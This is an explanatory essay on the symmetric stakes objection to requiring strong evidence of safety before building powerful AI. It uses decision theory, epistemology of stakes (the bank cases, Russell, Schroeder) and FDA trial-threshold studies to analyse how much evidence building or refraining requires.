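# The symmetric stakes objection to demanding strong evidence before building powerful AI

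## What is the objection, and what demand does it answer?

Several companies are trying to build powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work better than people. Many researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Many of them also think it could cure diseases and make the world far richer. The symmetric stakes objection is a response to the demand that, because the possible harm is so large, nobody build powerful AI without unusually strong evidence that it is safe. According to the objection, not building it, or building it late, could also be catastrophic, so the size of the stakes cannot by itself be a reason to hold back.

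Campaigners, philosophers and bloggers have demanded strong evidence of safety before anyone builds powerful AI. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, an essay by someone who had just finished a twelve-week course on AI safety, gives a very simple version of the demand. It suggests that, given the stakes, nobody should build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a common name for powerful AI) until people are "far more confident in its safety". The demand rests on a more general rule, the stakes-sensitive standard: the more harm would follow if a claim were false, the more evidence a person needs before relying on it.

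### The same evidence, higher stakes

The usual illustration is a pair of stories that the philosopher Keith DeRose devised in 1992 and Jason Stanley retold in 2005. *A Remark on the Bank Cases* (Barz 2021) gives Stanley's version in full. Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday with paychecks to deposit, but the lines at the bank are long. Hannah found the bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the first story, no bill is due, so she says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow and they can deposit the checks then. In the second, she has the same evidence, but a bill is coming due and the account is almost empty. When Sarah points out that banks do change their hours, Hannah concedes that she does not know the bank will be open.

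Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hannah's credence that the bank opens on Saturday is 0.95, where a credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and expected cost is the same sum for costs. Let standing in line have a cost of 1. With no bill due, finding the bank closed has a cost of perhaps 2, so driving on has an expected cost of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and she should drive on. With the bill due, finding the bank closed has a cost of, say, 100, so driving on has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and she should get in line. Her credence is the same in both cases, but the evidential bar, the lowest probability a claim must have before it is right to act on it, rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The bar rises with the stakes ratio, which is the cost of wrongly acting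 on a claim divided by the benefit of rightly acting on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether Hannah also lost some knowledge. Those who think she did hold a view called pragmatic encroachment, on which practical stakes help determine what a person knows. *Pragmatic Encroachment* (Lloyd 2026) illustrates it with two sandwiches that look alike, one with peanut butter and one without nuts. The host remembers which is which, then learns that a guest has a severe peanut allergy. If knowing something makes it appropriate to act on it, and the host should not now serve the guest a sandwich from memory, then the host no longer knows which is which. Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence bears on what a person should believe, reply that the host knows as much as before and that only the right action has changed.

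The stories are fairly weak evidence. Barz thinks readers interpret the claim about the bank differently in each one. In the relaxed story they take it to mean "the bank is usually open on Saturdays", and in the tense one "the bank will be open this Saturday". Hannah's memory supports the first claim much better than the second. *Are folks purists or pragmatic encroachers* also reports that experiments have not consistently found that stakes change people's judgements about knowledge.

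None of this has to undermine the demand for strong evidence about AI, which relies only on the part about action. An evidentialist can believe that a system is safe and still think it wrong to build, just as Hannah can believe that the bank will be open and still get in line. Another difference between believing and acting will matter for the objection. A person can believe neither a claim nor its denial, but a developer has to either build or refrain from building.

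The philosophy of science has an older version of this standard. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxin needs to be surer than someone checking belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

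Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. A natural reply to Rudner is that scientists should just report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. The dispute continues in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç 2025), which argues that letting social values determine how much evidence a scientific conclusion needs invites wishful thinking. The paper distinguishes having enough evidence for a scientific conclusion from having enough for a practical decision. The demand for strong evidence before building powerful AI seems to survive this distinction, since whether to build a system is a practical decision.

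### From bank hours to powerful AI

The same reasoning applies to the claim "this system is safe enough to build" as to "the bank will be open tomorrow". If the claim about the system is false, everyone could die, so the bar for accepting it should be very high. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, tried to say roughly how high. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle, while NASA engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. Price wanted something much safer for AI and suggested the rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people might accept from AI that threatens the species. Price also argued that people who want to dismiss the worry must meet the heavier burden of proof, much as the prosecution must in a criminal trial, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe is so much worse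 than wrongly worrying about one.

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for even less agreement about the facts. Chappell, a philosopher, thinks superintelligence is a matter of time and that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of it within five years. Chappell adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that even a slow arrival could gradually take power out of human hands. Chappell concludes that a credible near-term risk of that kind warrants urgent research and precautions. One commenter replied that any single decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence and that current language models are not a step towards it. Chappell answered that this decade is not typical, because it has already brought startling progress. That answer looks better now than it did in January.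 In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

Price and Chappell want people to take the risk seriously and to spend effort on it. That is a small demand compared with a catastrophe, and someone who thinks the stakes are symmetric can accept nearly all of it. Chappell says that the form the precautions should take is a matter for further discussion.

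A demand not to build requires much more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. They call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support for going ahead. The first condition is an evidential bar, set by agreement among scientists rather than by a number. Public support is a different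 kind of condition, since the public could back a dangerous system or reject a safe one.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and says it is not a ban "in the usual sense". That description is accurate only if someone can meet the requirement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) endorses a similar standard. It recommends that technical teams make an affirmative safety case, showing that risk is below an acceptable threshold, before they pass each of a series of checkpoints. It also concedes that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before anyone has trained the models. If so, a rule against building until there is proof could become a permanent ban that nobody chose, and anyone assessing the rule has to consider what the world would lose by never building powerful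 AI.

### The objection, step by step

In numbered form the objection goes like this:

1. The more harm would follow if a claim were false, the more evidence a person needs before relying on it.
2. Anyone who builds powerful AI relies on the claim that it is safe enough to build. If that claim is false, the result could be a catastrophe.
3. So building powerful AI requires unusually strong evidence. (From 1 and 2.)
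4. Anyone who refrains or delays also relies on a claim: that the world can afford to go without powerful AI, or to wait for it.
5. If that claim is false, the result could also be a catastrophe, through forgone benefits, delayed defences or less careful builders.
6. So refraining and delaying also require unusually strong evidence. (From 1, 4 and 5.)
7. So high stakes alone give no special reason to refrain or delay.

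The objector accepts the original demand in full as steps 1 to 3 and adds steps 4 and 5. The bank cases make this addition easy to miss, because Hannah can always play it safe by standing in line, with little inconvenience. Suppose instead that standing in line would make Sarah miss an urgent operation. The bill is just as pressing, but that is no longer enough to settle what they should do. The objector thinks powerful AI is like this second case, because the cautious option also has a serious downside.

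Forgone benefits are the good that people lose if powerful AI comes late or never. For instance, some people would die of diseases it would have cured. The Statement's supporters reply that controllable AI tools, built for specific problems in health, energy and education, could supply much of this good without superintelligence. If they are right, the loss is much smaller than it looks.

Delayed defences are a loss because powerful AI might help people stop a pandemic or fend off other AI, and until it exists they face those dangers without it. The third loss occurs when a careful developer holds back and a less careful one builds the system anyway, with worse safeguards or worse intentions.

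Step 7 removes one reason for holding back but gives no reason to go ahead. Some people want the argument to show that developers should build, and others might read it as showing that no choice is justified. Either conclusion would need further premises about how likely each catastrophe is and how bad it would be.

In debates about regulation, the demand for strong evidence often falls on people who want to regulate AI rather than on those who want to build it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. They warn that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that people used similar rhetoric to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. Their complaint has the same structure as the symmetric stakes objection, because in both cases one side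 accuses the other of counting only one kind of error.

Amodei (2026), who heads a company that would have to stop, makes the objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. The essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not get to powerful AI first and that "there are great benefits to AI". Amodei also describes well-directed AI systems as likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The essay therefore includes all three losses, although it also argues for slowing down and proposes legislation to do so.

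Amodei also gives a different kind of reason in the same sentence. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The demand is for evidence of this claim, and losses from not building, however large, are not evidence that building is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the claim more than he argues for it, which seems fair for the opening of the essay. Amodei's sentence also reverses the default in the Statement on Superintelligence, because he would have building continue unless Anthropic came to think it could not be safe, whereas the Statement's signatories want nobody to build until there is good evidence of safety.

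### Never, later, and one developer abstaining

"Not building" can mean that humanity never builds powerful AI, that everyone holds off for some years before building it, or that one developer, a company or perhaps a country, abstains while the others continue. People who raise the objection often switch between these meanings, and the losses are quite different in each case.

| | Forgone benefits | Delayed defences | Less careful builders |
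|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity never builds | Total and permanent | Never arrive | None, if everyone complies |
| Humanity builds later | Lost for the years of delay | Arrive late | Only if someone evades the rules |
| One developer abstains | Small, because others build | Small delay, but others control them | The main loss |

No row has all three losses at full size. An objector who adds the permanent loss of every benefit to the danger of a reckless rival is combining losses from different situations, because if the rival builds powerful AI, the world has not gone without it. Amodei avoided this mistake in his September essay, where he wrote that not building AI either "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. The November sentence gives both as reasons against "stopping or pausing" without specifying who would stop.

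Most serious proposals call for building powerful AI later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, recommends conservative limits on AI development because the field cannot reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities. According to the paper, a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might also be too short. The objector's best reply to such a plan concerns the years of waiting and the risk of cheating. The paper gives some support to the worry about cheating, since it estimates that to keep verification equally strong, the minimum size of the chip clusters inspectors monitor would have to shrink each year to a third of the previous year's.

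The rows are harder to separate when an agreement is partial. If American companies stop and Chinese ones continue from somewhat further behind, people lose some years of benefits and the less careful builder may still finish first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives different answers for different situations. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume American development only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

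## Do high stakes on both sides raise the evidence needed for both choices?

If the only options are to build powerful AI or to refrain, and the aim is to choose the one with the higher expected value, anything that raises the threshold of evidence for building lowers the threshold for refraining by the same amount. When the stakes are equally large on both sides, both thresholds are 50%. The two choices therefore cannot both need unusually strong evidence, contrary to steps 3 and 6 of the objection.

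### Deriving the bar

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell derived the rule behind this in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher* (2017). He wanted to know what "high stakes" would have to mean if pragmatic encroachers are right that stakes help determine what a person knows. He took three ideas from them: people can act on what they know, acting on a claim requires a high enough credence in it, and more is at stake in a claim exactly when the required credence is higher. Combined with the standard rule of maximising expected value, these ideas determine how to measure stakes.

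For AI the derivation goes as follows. Suppose a developer must either build a system or refrain. If the system is safe, building turns out better than refraining by an amount G. If it is unsafe, building turns out worse than refraining by an amount L. Let p be the developer's credence that the system is safe. Building then has at least as high an expected value as refraining when

p × G ≥ (1 − p) × L

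which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) ≥ L / G

The left side is the odds that the system is safe, so a credence of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1. The right side is the stakes ratio. Solving for p gives the threshold for building, L / (L + G). Refraining has at least as high an expected value when the credence that the system is unsafe, 1 − p, is at least G / (L + G). The two thresholds add to 1.

Here are some invented values:

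| L (loss from building if unsafe) | G (gain from building if safe) | Stakes ratio | Bar for building | Bar for refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 10 | 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1000 | 1000 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

The top row shows the case that people who demand strong evidence have in mind. The two middle rows have the same bars, although the stakes are a hundred times as high in one as in the other. In the bottom row, refraining is the choice that needs strong evidence, and nobody should refrain unless they are almost sure that the system is unsafe.

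L and G measure differences between building and refraining, and the three losses that the objector lists change their sizes. Forgone benefits and delayed defences make G larger. If a less careful rival would build something just as dangerous anyway, L is smaller, because refraining would not have prevented the catastrophe. All of these lower the bar for building, but may not lower it enough. If L is 1000, raising G from 10 to 250 lowers the required probability that the system is safe from 99% to 80%. A developer who is 70% sure that the system is safe should still refrain.

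By the same arithmetic, Price's aviation-based limit of one in 10 million is right for a choice between building and refraining only if L is about ten million times G. Anyone who defends the limit therefore needs a view about how much we would forgo without powerful AI, as well as how bad extinction would be.

Russell's derivation requires that the truth of the claim not depend on which option the person picks. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, "it will rain today" meets this condition, but "my umbrella will get lost today" does not. "This system would be safe if someone built it" also seems to meet it, but "there will be no AI catastrophe" does not, since building affects whether there is one. Russell also gives a version for more than two options, in which an option has to beat every alternative, so the evidence needed depends on the alternative that is hardest to beat.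 A third option with little downside, such as waiting for a decisive test, can therefore raise the evidence needed for both building and refraining.

Step 1 of the objection therefore needs correcting. Greater harm from acting on a false claim raises the evidence a person needs only if the benefit of acting on the claim when it is true stays the same. Unless that condition holds, step 3 does not follow from the size of the catastrophe, and step 6 does not follow from the size of the forgone benefits. Step 7 survives because large stakes alone give no special reason to refrain. But the objector reaches it by showing that building may require less evidence than it seemed to, rather than that refraining requires equally strong evidence.

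### Long odds and large sums

Russell imagines one person choosing between Box A and Box B, exactly one of which contains £1, and another person facing the same choice with a prize of £1,000. For each of them, acting on the claim that the money is in Box A loses as much if the claim is false as it gains if the claim is true. The stakes ratio is 1 for both, so by Russell's measure they have equal stakes in the money being in Box A. He admits that this is a bit counter-intuitive.

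He thinks it leaves people who believe that knowledge depends on the stakes with three options. They can give up standard decision theory, accept a measure of stakes that clashes with some of their intuitions, or give up the idea that the amount at stake determines how much evidence knowledge requires. They could do the last by dropping pragmatic encroachment or by describing it in some other way.

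The box example seems right about action, which is all that the demand about AI concerns. A person with £1,000 at stake has reason to pay more to look inside first, if someone offers her the chance, but she has no reason to want better evidence before opening Box A than before opening Box B.

Weatherson (2024), in *Interests*, defends the same inequality and concludes that long odds raise the evidence needed, but high stakes do not. In one of his examples, Blaise has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, and a supernatural visitor offers him a bet on it. An infant somewhere gets one second of pure joy if the date is right, but all of humanity suffers for eternity if it is wrong. Blaise takes the bet, which is a terrible decision even though the book is right.

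Darja's case has far less at stake. She remembers the date of Franz Ferdinand's assassination from a book, and a quiz will pay her $50 for the correct date. She is allowed to look it up online first, but suppose she would pay five cents to avoid the nuisance. Compared with looking it up, answering from memory gains her five cents if her memory is right and loses her $49.95 if it is wrong. The stakes ratio is 999 and the bar is 99.9%, much higher than the bar for a developer with 1000 to lose and 1000 to gain.

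Both characters have a safe option with almost no downside. If the world would lose as little by refraining from powerful AI as Blaise would have lost by declining the bet, the demand for near-certainty would clearly be right. The objector has to show that the world would lose much more, and estimate roughly how much more, because the evidence needed depends on the ratio between the stakes on each side.

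### Other things people mean by stakes

Russell was extending an argument from Anderson and Hawthorne's *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes* (2019). Pragmatic encroachers commonly rely on two ideas: that being less than certain sometimes changes what a person should do, and that higher stakes make it harder to know. Anderson and Hawthorne argue, against a common assumption, that these ideas do not support each other.

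One measure of stakes they consider is the largest regret a decision could lead to, where regret is how much worse an act turns out than the alternative would have. On this measure, a decision with higher stakes can have a lower bar. Darja can regret losing at most $49.95, and her bar is 99.9%, while the person with the £1,000 boxes can regret losing much more, and her bar is 50%. Decisions with equal stakes can also have different bars. A developer with L = 1000 and G = 10 and another with L = G = 1000 could each regret a loss of 1000, but the first needs to be 99% sure that the system is safe and the second 50%.

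Anderson and Hawthorne also change the bank case by adding a downside to the cautious option. Jones has a check to deposit and faces the same stakes as Hannah when her bill is due. Then he learns that standing in line on Friday would mean missing his son's birthday party. With the invented numbers from the original story, L was 99 and G was 1. If missing the party raises the harm of standing in line from 1 to 50, L and G are both 50 and the bar drops from 99% to 50%. Jones should now go to the party. But they say it seems bizarre that he could come to know the bank's opening hours by hearing about a birthday.

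Fantl and McGrath (2019), both pragmatic encroachers, concede the point about regret in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*. They reply that they never claimed that higher stakes always make knowledge harder, and that they know of no pragmatic encroacher who would put it so baldly. They claim that in some pairs of cases, such as the original bank stories, a difference in stakes changes what someone knows while the evidence stays the same. This reply may well rescue pragmatic encroachment, but it doesn't support step 1 of the objection, which is the general claim they disown.

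Fantl and McGrath's answer about Jones is more useful. They point out that it would sound just as strange for him to say that, since the party is on Friday, he can assume the bank is open on Saturday. He has good reason to act as if the bank will be open, but he cannot rest content that it will be or stop worrying about the check. They conclude that relying on a claim takes more than finding that the best act is the one that would be best if the claim were true.

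The same is true of a developer with L = G who is 60% sure that a system is safe. Building has the higher expected value, partly because she would lose large benefits by refraining. But those benefits give her no grounds to assume that the system is safe, and she should plan for the 40% chance that it is not. If she used the benefits of powerful AI to justify weaker monitoring, she would be making the mistake that Jones avoids.

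Campaigners and objectors may disagree partly because the word "stakes" is ambiguous. Benton (2018), in *Pragmatic Encroachment and Theistic Knowledge*, distinguishes a sense that covers only what a person already has and could lose from one that also covers gains she could miss. In the first sense, refraining from building powerful AI puts little at stake, since nobody yet has the cures and wealth it might bring. An expected value calculation counts both losses and missed gains. A person who thinks losing something is worse than never getting it can give L a higher value, but she cannot leave the missed gains out of G.

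Benton also measures stakes, drawing on ideas in Anderson and Hawthorne, by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. That gap is the same for a claim and its denial, so by this measure the stakes are symmetric in every decision, even in the original bank story, where the cautious option is obviously right. Russell's ratios for a claim and its denial are instead inverses of each other, so a ratio of 100 for "the system is safe" means a ratio of 1/100 for "the system is unsafe". An objector who establishes only that the gap between the best and worst outcomes is enormous has not yet shown anything about how much evidence is needed.

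In *What's a(t) stake?*, Baumann thinks Russell's measure puts the stakes too low in some cases. He imagines a fork in the road where one way leads to heaven and the other to hell, with a 50% chance that heaven is to the left. Russell's ratio for "heaven is to the left" is 1, which is lower than his ratio for a bank being open when a bill is due. Baumann finds that very implausible. He prefers to multiply the chance that a claim is false by how much worse acting on it turns out if it is false than if it is true.

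However, Baumann proposes this as a measure of the stakes that matter for knowledge. He accepts that Russell has captured the stakes that matter for choosing the best act, and at the fork, left and right are equally good choices. Building AI is an act, so Russell's measure is the relevant one here. Baumann's measure also assesses each act on its own, so if applied to AI, it would leave out the benefits forgone by not building.

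The last ambiguity is whether the stakes depend on a claim being true or on someone believing it or relying on it. Worsnip (2015) draws this distinction in *Two Kinds of Stakes*. He thinks it creates a dilemma for people who hold that what someone knows depends partly on the stakes. Only the first kind of stakes fits their intuitions about who knows what, but only the second preserves the link between knowledge and practical reasoning that made their view attractive.

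How much depends on whether something happens can be very different from how much depends on a decision about it. Baumann describes a tornado that might hit his house and that nobody can do anything about. The outcome matters a lot, even though his decision makes no difference. Armendt (2009), in *Stakes and Beliefs*, contrasts his own topic with Pascal's wager, where what is at stake depends on whether one holds the belief.

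The claim that powerful AI could make the future wonderful or end it is about how much depends on whether the AI is safe. Working out L and G also requires saying what would happen under each option, both if the AI is safe and if it isn't. For a small developer whose rivals will go ahead regardless, the outcome might depend almost entirely on whether AI is safe and very little on what that developer does. L and G would then both be small, and the evidence needed would still depend on their ratio.

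### Rules other than expected value

The 50% result assumes that people should maximise expected value and that they have one precise credence. Someone who favours caution can reject either assumption.

A mild form of risk aversion needs no new rule, because L and G already include it. If each extra year of life or unit of wealth matters less than the one before, then losing a given amount does more harm than gaining the same amount does good.

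A stronger form of risk aversion gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. For example, a person might value an act at its worst outcome plus a fraction of the difference between its worst and best outcomes. Under expected value, that fraction is p, the probability of the best outcome. A risk-averse person could use p², which is smaller. Suppose L = G and refraining has the same result whether or not the system is safe. Building is then worthwhile only if p² is at least 0.5, so the bar for building rises from 50% to about 71%, and the bar for refraining falls to about 29%. The bars still move in opposite directions, and multiplying both L and G by 100 changes neither bar.

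The rule favours refraining only if refraining has a predictable result. If refraining is as much of a gamble as building, as at Baumann's fork, the same rule returns both thresholds to 50%. A risk-averse person therefore needs to know the background risk, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes while nobody has built powerful AI.

A worst-case rule ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If building could end in extinction and refraining could not, the rule forbids building unless the probability that the system is safe is 100%. If refraining could also end in extinction, perhaps through a pandemic that AI would have stopped, the worst outcomes are equal and the rule favors neither option. The rule is a poor basis for demanding strong evidence before building, because its verdict can change when someone thinks of one more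 possible disaster, however unlikely.

A related rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret. It favours building when G is larger than L and refraining when L is larger than G. Evidence about safety doesn't change the choice unless it provides certainty, so people who ask for strong evidence before anyone builds have little reason to want this rule.

The assumption of precise credences seems the hardest to defend for powerful AI. Experts disagree widely and there is no track record to consult, so a careful person might only be able to say that her credence in safety is between 0.3 and 0.8. With L = G, credences above 0.5 favour building and credences below it favour refraining. On a strict rule, one option is better only if it is better on every credence in the range, so building needs the whole range to be above 0.5 and refraining needs the whole range to be below it.

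In this situation both choices do need more evidence than she has, because the range is so wide. The size of the stakes doesn't contribute to this, since exactly the same credences would favour building if L and G were both a hundred times larger. She needs evidence that narrows the range, which it could do without making safety look any more or less likely overall.

### Drug approval

Drug regulators routinely face this kind of decision, and either error can lead to deaths. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a useless drug, patients suffer side effects for nothing, and if it rejects a drug that works, patients go without an effective treatment. By convention, trials give a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease.

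Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what chance of approving an ineffective drug would minimise the expected harm from both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment, they found that the best rate is between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional one, which is therefore much too strict. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly on average, the best rate is between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional one is somewhat too lax.

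An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), models a trial in which half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. In the model, the drug either has a modest benefit or has no benefit and harmful side effects, and each possibility has a 50% probability before the trial.

Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm of wrongly rejecting a working drug equal to the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated severity from American figures for 2010, by adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They applied the same formula to the harmful effects of medical treatment, and used the result, 0.07 per patient, as the harm of wrongly approving a useless drug for any disease. They also counted harm during the trial itself, because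 participants may be taking a useless and toxic drug, and each extra participant slightly delays a working drug for everyone else. They then looked for the combination of trial size and pass mark that minimises the expected harm for each of 25 leading causes of death.

In the terms used for AI, L is the harm from approving a drug that doesn't work, and G is the harm from rejecting one that does, which equals the benefit of approving it. The last column below uses their figures to calculate L / (L + G), the lowest probability that the drug works at which approving it is the better choice.

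| Disease | Severity (G) | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Bar for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 13% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.06% | 21% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.77% | 41% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 58% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 58% |

A pancreatic cancer drug that probably does not work can still deserve approval, because the disease is so bad that a 9% chance of helping is worth the side effects. Diabetes is on average slightly less bad than the drug's side effects, so a diabetes drug has to be more likely than not to work to deserve approval.

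The study also has a counterpart to Russell's boxes. When more people have a disease, the harm from both errors grows in the same proportion. Above about 200,000 patients, the best error rate stopped depending on the number of patients. The best trial size did grow with the number of patients. Larger stakes on both sides made it worth collecting more evidence, but they did not make the regulator stricter about approving or rejecting. For diseases with more than 500,000 patients, the best trial also became smaller as the disease became more severe, because every delay did more harm.

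Montazerhodjat and Lo call criticism of regulators as too cautious or too bold "uninformed and vacuous" if it doesn't specify the burden of disease. The same applies to anyone who calls the demand for strong evidence about AI too strict or too lenient without saying anything about L and G.

The drug figures look more precise than they are, because they use one estimate of the harm from side effects for every drug and assume a 50% starting probability. Even so, they draw on national data on deaths and disability, and nobody has anything similar for powerful AI. Drug regulators can also test a treatment on a couple of thousand people before millions take it. If that trial goes badly, the harm is limited to the participants, but a powerful AI system could fail badly enough during testing to harm everyone.

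Some people who work on medical devices have taken up the idea. According to *Leveraging Patient Preference Information in Medical Device Clinical Trial Design*, patients with a serious, fast-moving condition and no effective treatment may accept more uncertainty for earlier access, while patients with a milder condition and existing treatments may prefer to wait for better evidence. However, the conventional error rate remains influential. The first approach to trial design proposed in the FDA's guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier information, was calibration to the rate of wrong approvals. A 2026 post on a statistics blog, *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, points this out with some disappointment.

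## If the evidence settles neither side, is no choice justified?

A developer who is 55% sure that a system is safe should not believe that it is safe, and she should not believe that it is unsafe either. She should withhold, which means believing neither a claim nor its denial. It is tempting to conclude that she has no justified choice at all:

1. A choice is justified only if the person making it is justified in believing the claim it relies on.
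2. Building relies on the claim that the system is safe enough to build. Refraining relies on the claim that the world can afford to go without it.
3. When the evidence is mixed and the stakes are large on both sides, nobody is justified in believing either claim.
4. So neither choice is justified.

Step 3 is often true. The argument fails at step 1, because people can have good reason to act on a claim they do not believe.

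### Ties in belief and ties in action

Brunero, in *Practical Reasons, Theoretical Reasons, and Permissive and Prohibitive Balancing*, compares two people. John has good reasons to go to a party and equally good reasons to study in the library, so he may do either. Jane is wondering whether John will come to the party. One reliable friend says he is planning to, and another saw someone who looked like him heading for the library with a backpack full of books. Her evidence is equally strong in both directions, but she may not pick a belief and has to withhold judgment.

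The same contrast holds if John's reasons are too different to compare, as they might be in a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. It also applies to the developer whose credence in safety could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. If L, the loss from building an unsafe system, equals G, the gain from building a safe one, she cannot show that either building or refraining is better. But either option would be wrong only if the other were better. As long as "better than" never runs in a circle, any finite list of options includes at least one that has no better alternative on the list.

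Brunero also considers what happens when the reasons on both sides get stronger. If the weather is so awful that John should stay at home, new and equally strong reasons for going to the party and for going to the library may leave him free to do either again. If Jane gets new and equally strong evidence on both sides, she still has to withhold judgment. In John's case, larger stakes on both sides make both outings easier to justify, and they rule out staying at home. The argument for paralysis instead assumes that larger stakes on both sides make every choice harder to justify.

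### Three options for belief

Even if Jane's evidence were slightly better on one side, she should probably still withhold. Gilbert Harman thought this showed that belief and action follow different rules, since a slight advantage is enough to justify an act. In *stakes, withholding, and the subject-sensitivity of ‘knows’*, a draft of an article published in 2012, Schroeder (2008) replied that Harman had overlooked the option of withholding. Reasons against believing a claim include reasons to withhold as well as reasons to believe its denial. A person should believe the claim only if her reasons support believing it at least as well as they support each alternative.

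In Schroeder's model these reasons come from evidence and from the costs of error. Let E be the weight of the evidence for a claim, and F the cost of believing the claim if it is false. E′ and F′ are the same quantities for its denial. Let N be the cost of having no belief either way. The cost of wrongly believing something counts in favour of both alternatives to believing it, and N counts in favour of both beliefs, which gives these totals:

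| Option | Total support |
|---|---|
| Believe the claim | E + F′ + N |
| Believe its denial | E′ + F + N |
| Withhold | F + F′ |

Schroeder derives two conditions under which a person can have better evidence for a claim than for its denial and still not be justified in believing it:

- **Condition A: F − N > E.** Wrongly believing the claim costs more than having no belief, and the difference outweighs the evidence for the claim. Withholding is then better than believing it.
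- **Condition B: F > F′.** Wrongly believing the claim costs more than wrongly believing its denial.

Schroeder writes that whenever condition B holds, believing the denial is more rational than believing the claim. His totals do not quite support this. The difference in how bad the two errors would be, F − F′, must also exceed the difference in evidence, E − E′, so a slightly worse error cannot outweigh strong evidence.

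Both conditions hold in the original bank story when the bill is due. Hannah could lose her house if she wrongly believes that the bank will be open on Saturday, but she only has to wait in line if she wrongly believes that it will be closed. Schroeder invented further cases to separate the conditions.

In Forced Choice, High Stakes, it is twenty minutes to noon on Saturday, and Hannah and Sarah have to deposit their paychecks that day to cover a bill. Only one of the bank's two branches is open until noon, and they have time to try only one. Hannah found the Chapala Street branch open two weeks ago, so she says she knows it is the open one. Going to the wrong branch would be very bad, and going to neither would be just as bad. This makes it a forced choice, meaning that waiting is either impossible or as bad as choosing wrongly. F, F′ and N are all high and equal, so neither condition holds.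 Schroeder concluded that the high stakes do not stop Hannah from knowing.

In NASA Engineering, Hannah and Sarah are choosing between two new alloys for part of a space shuttle, and a mistake could kill astronauts. Preliminary research shows that one alloy holds up better below 300 degrees. Most alloys that do well below 300 degrees also do well at shuttle temperatures, but Hannah points out that some don't, and that they need more research to find out. A mistake in either direction is equally deadly, so condition B does not hold. But the engineers can wait, so N is low and condition A holds, which means they should withhold judgment.

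Schroeder's Game Show case illustrates the remaining combination. Contestants lose all their winnings if they fail to answer in time or wrongly answer "yes", but keep them if they wrongly answer "no". Condition A does not hold, because withholding an answer loses them their winnings, but condition B does, because a wrong "yes" is worse than a wrong "no". Schroeder admits that this case is more controversial than the others.

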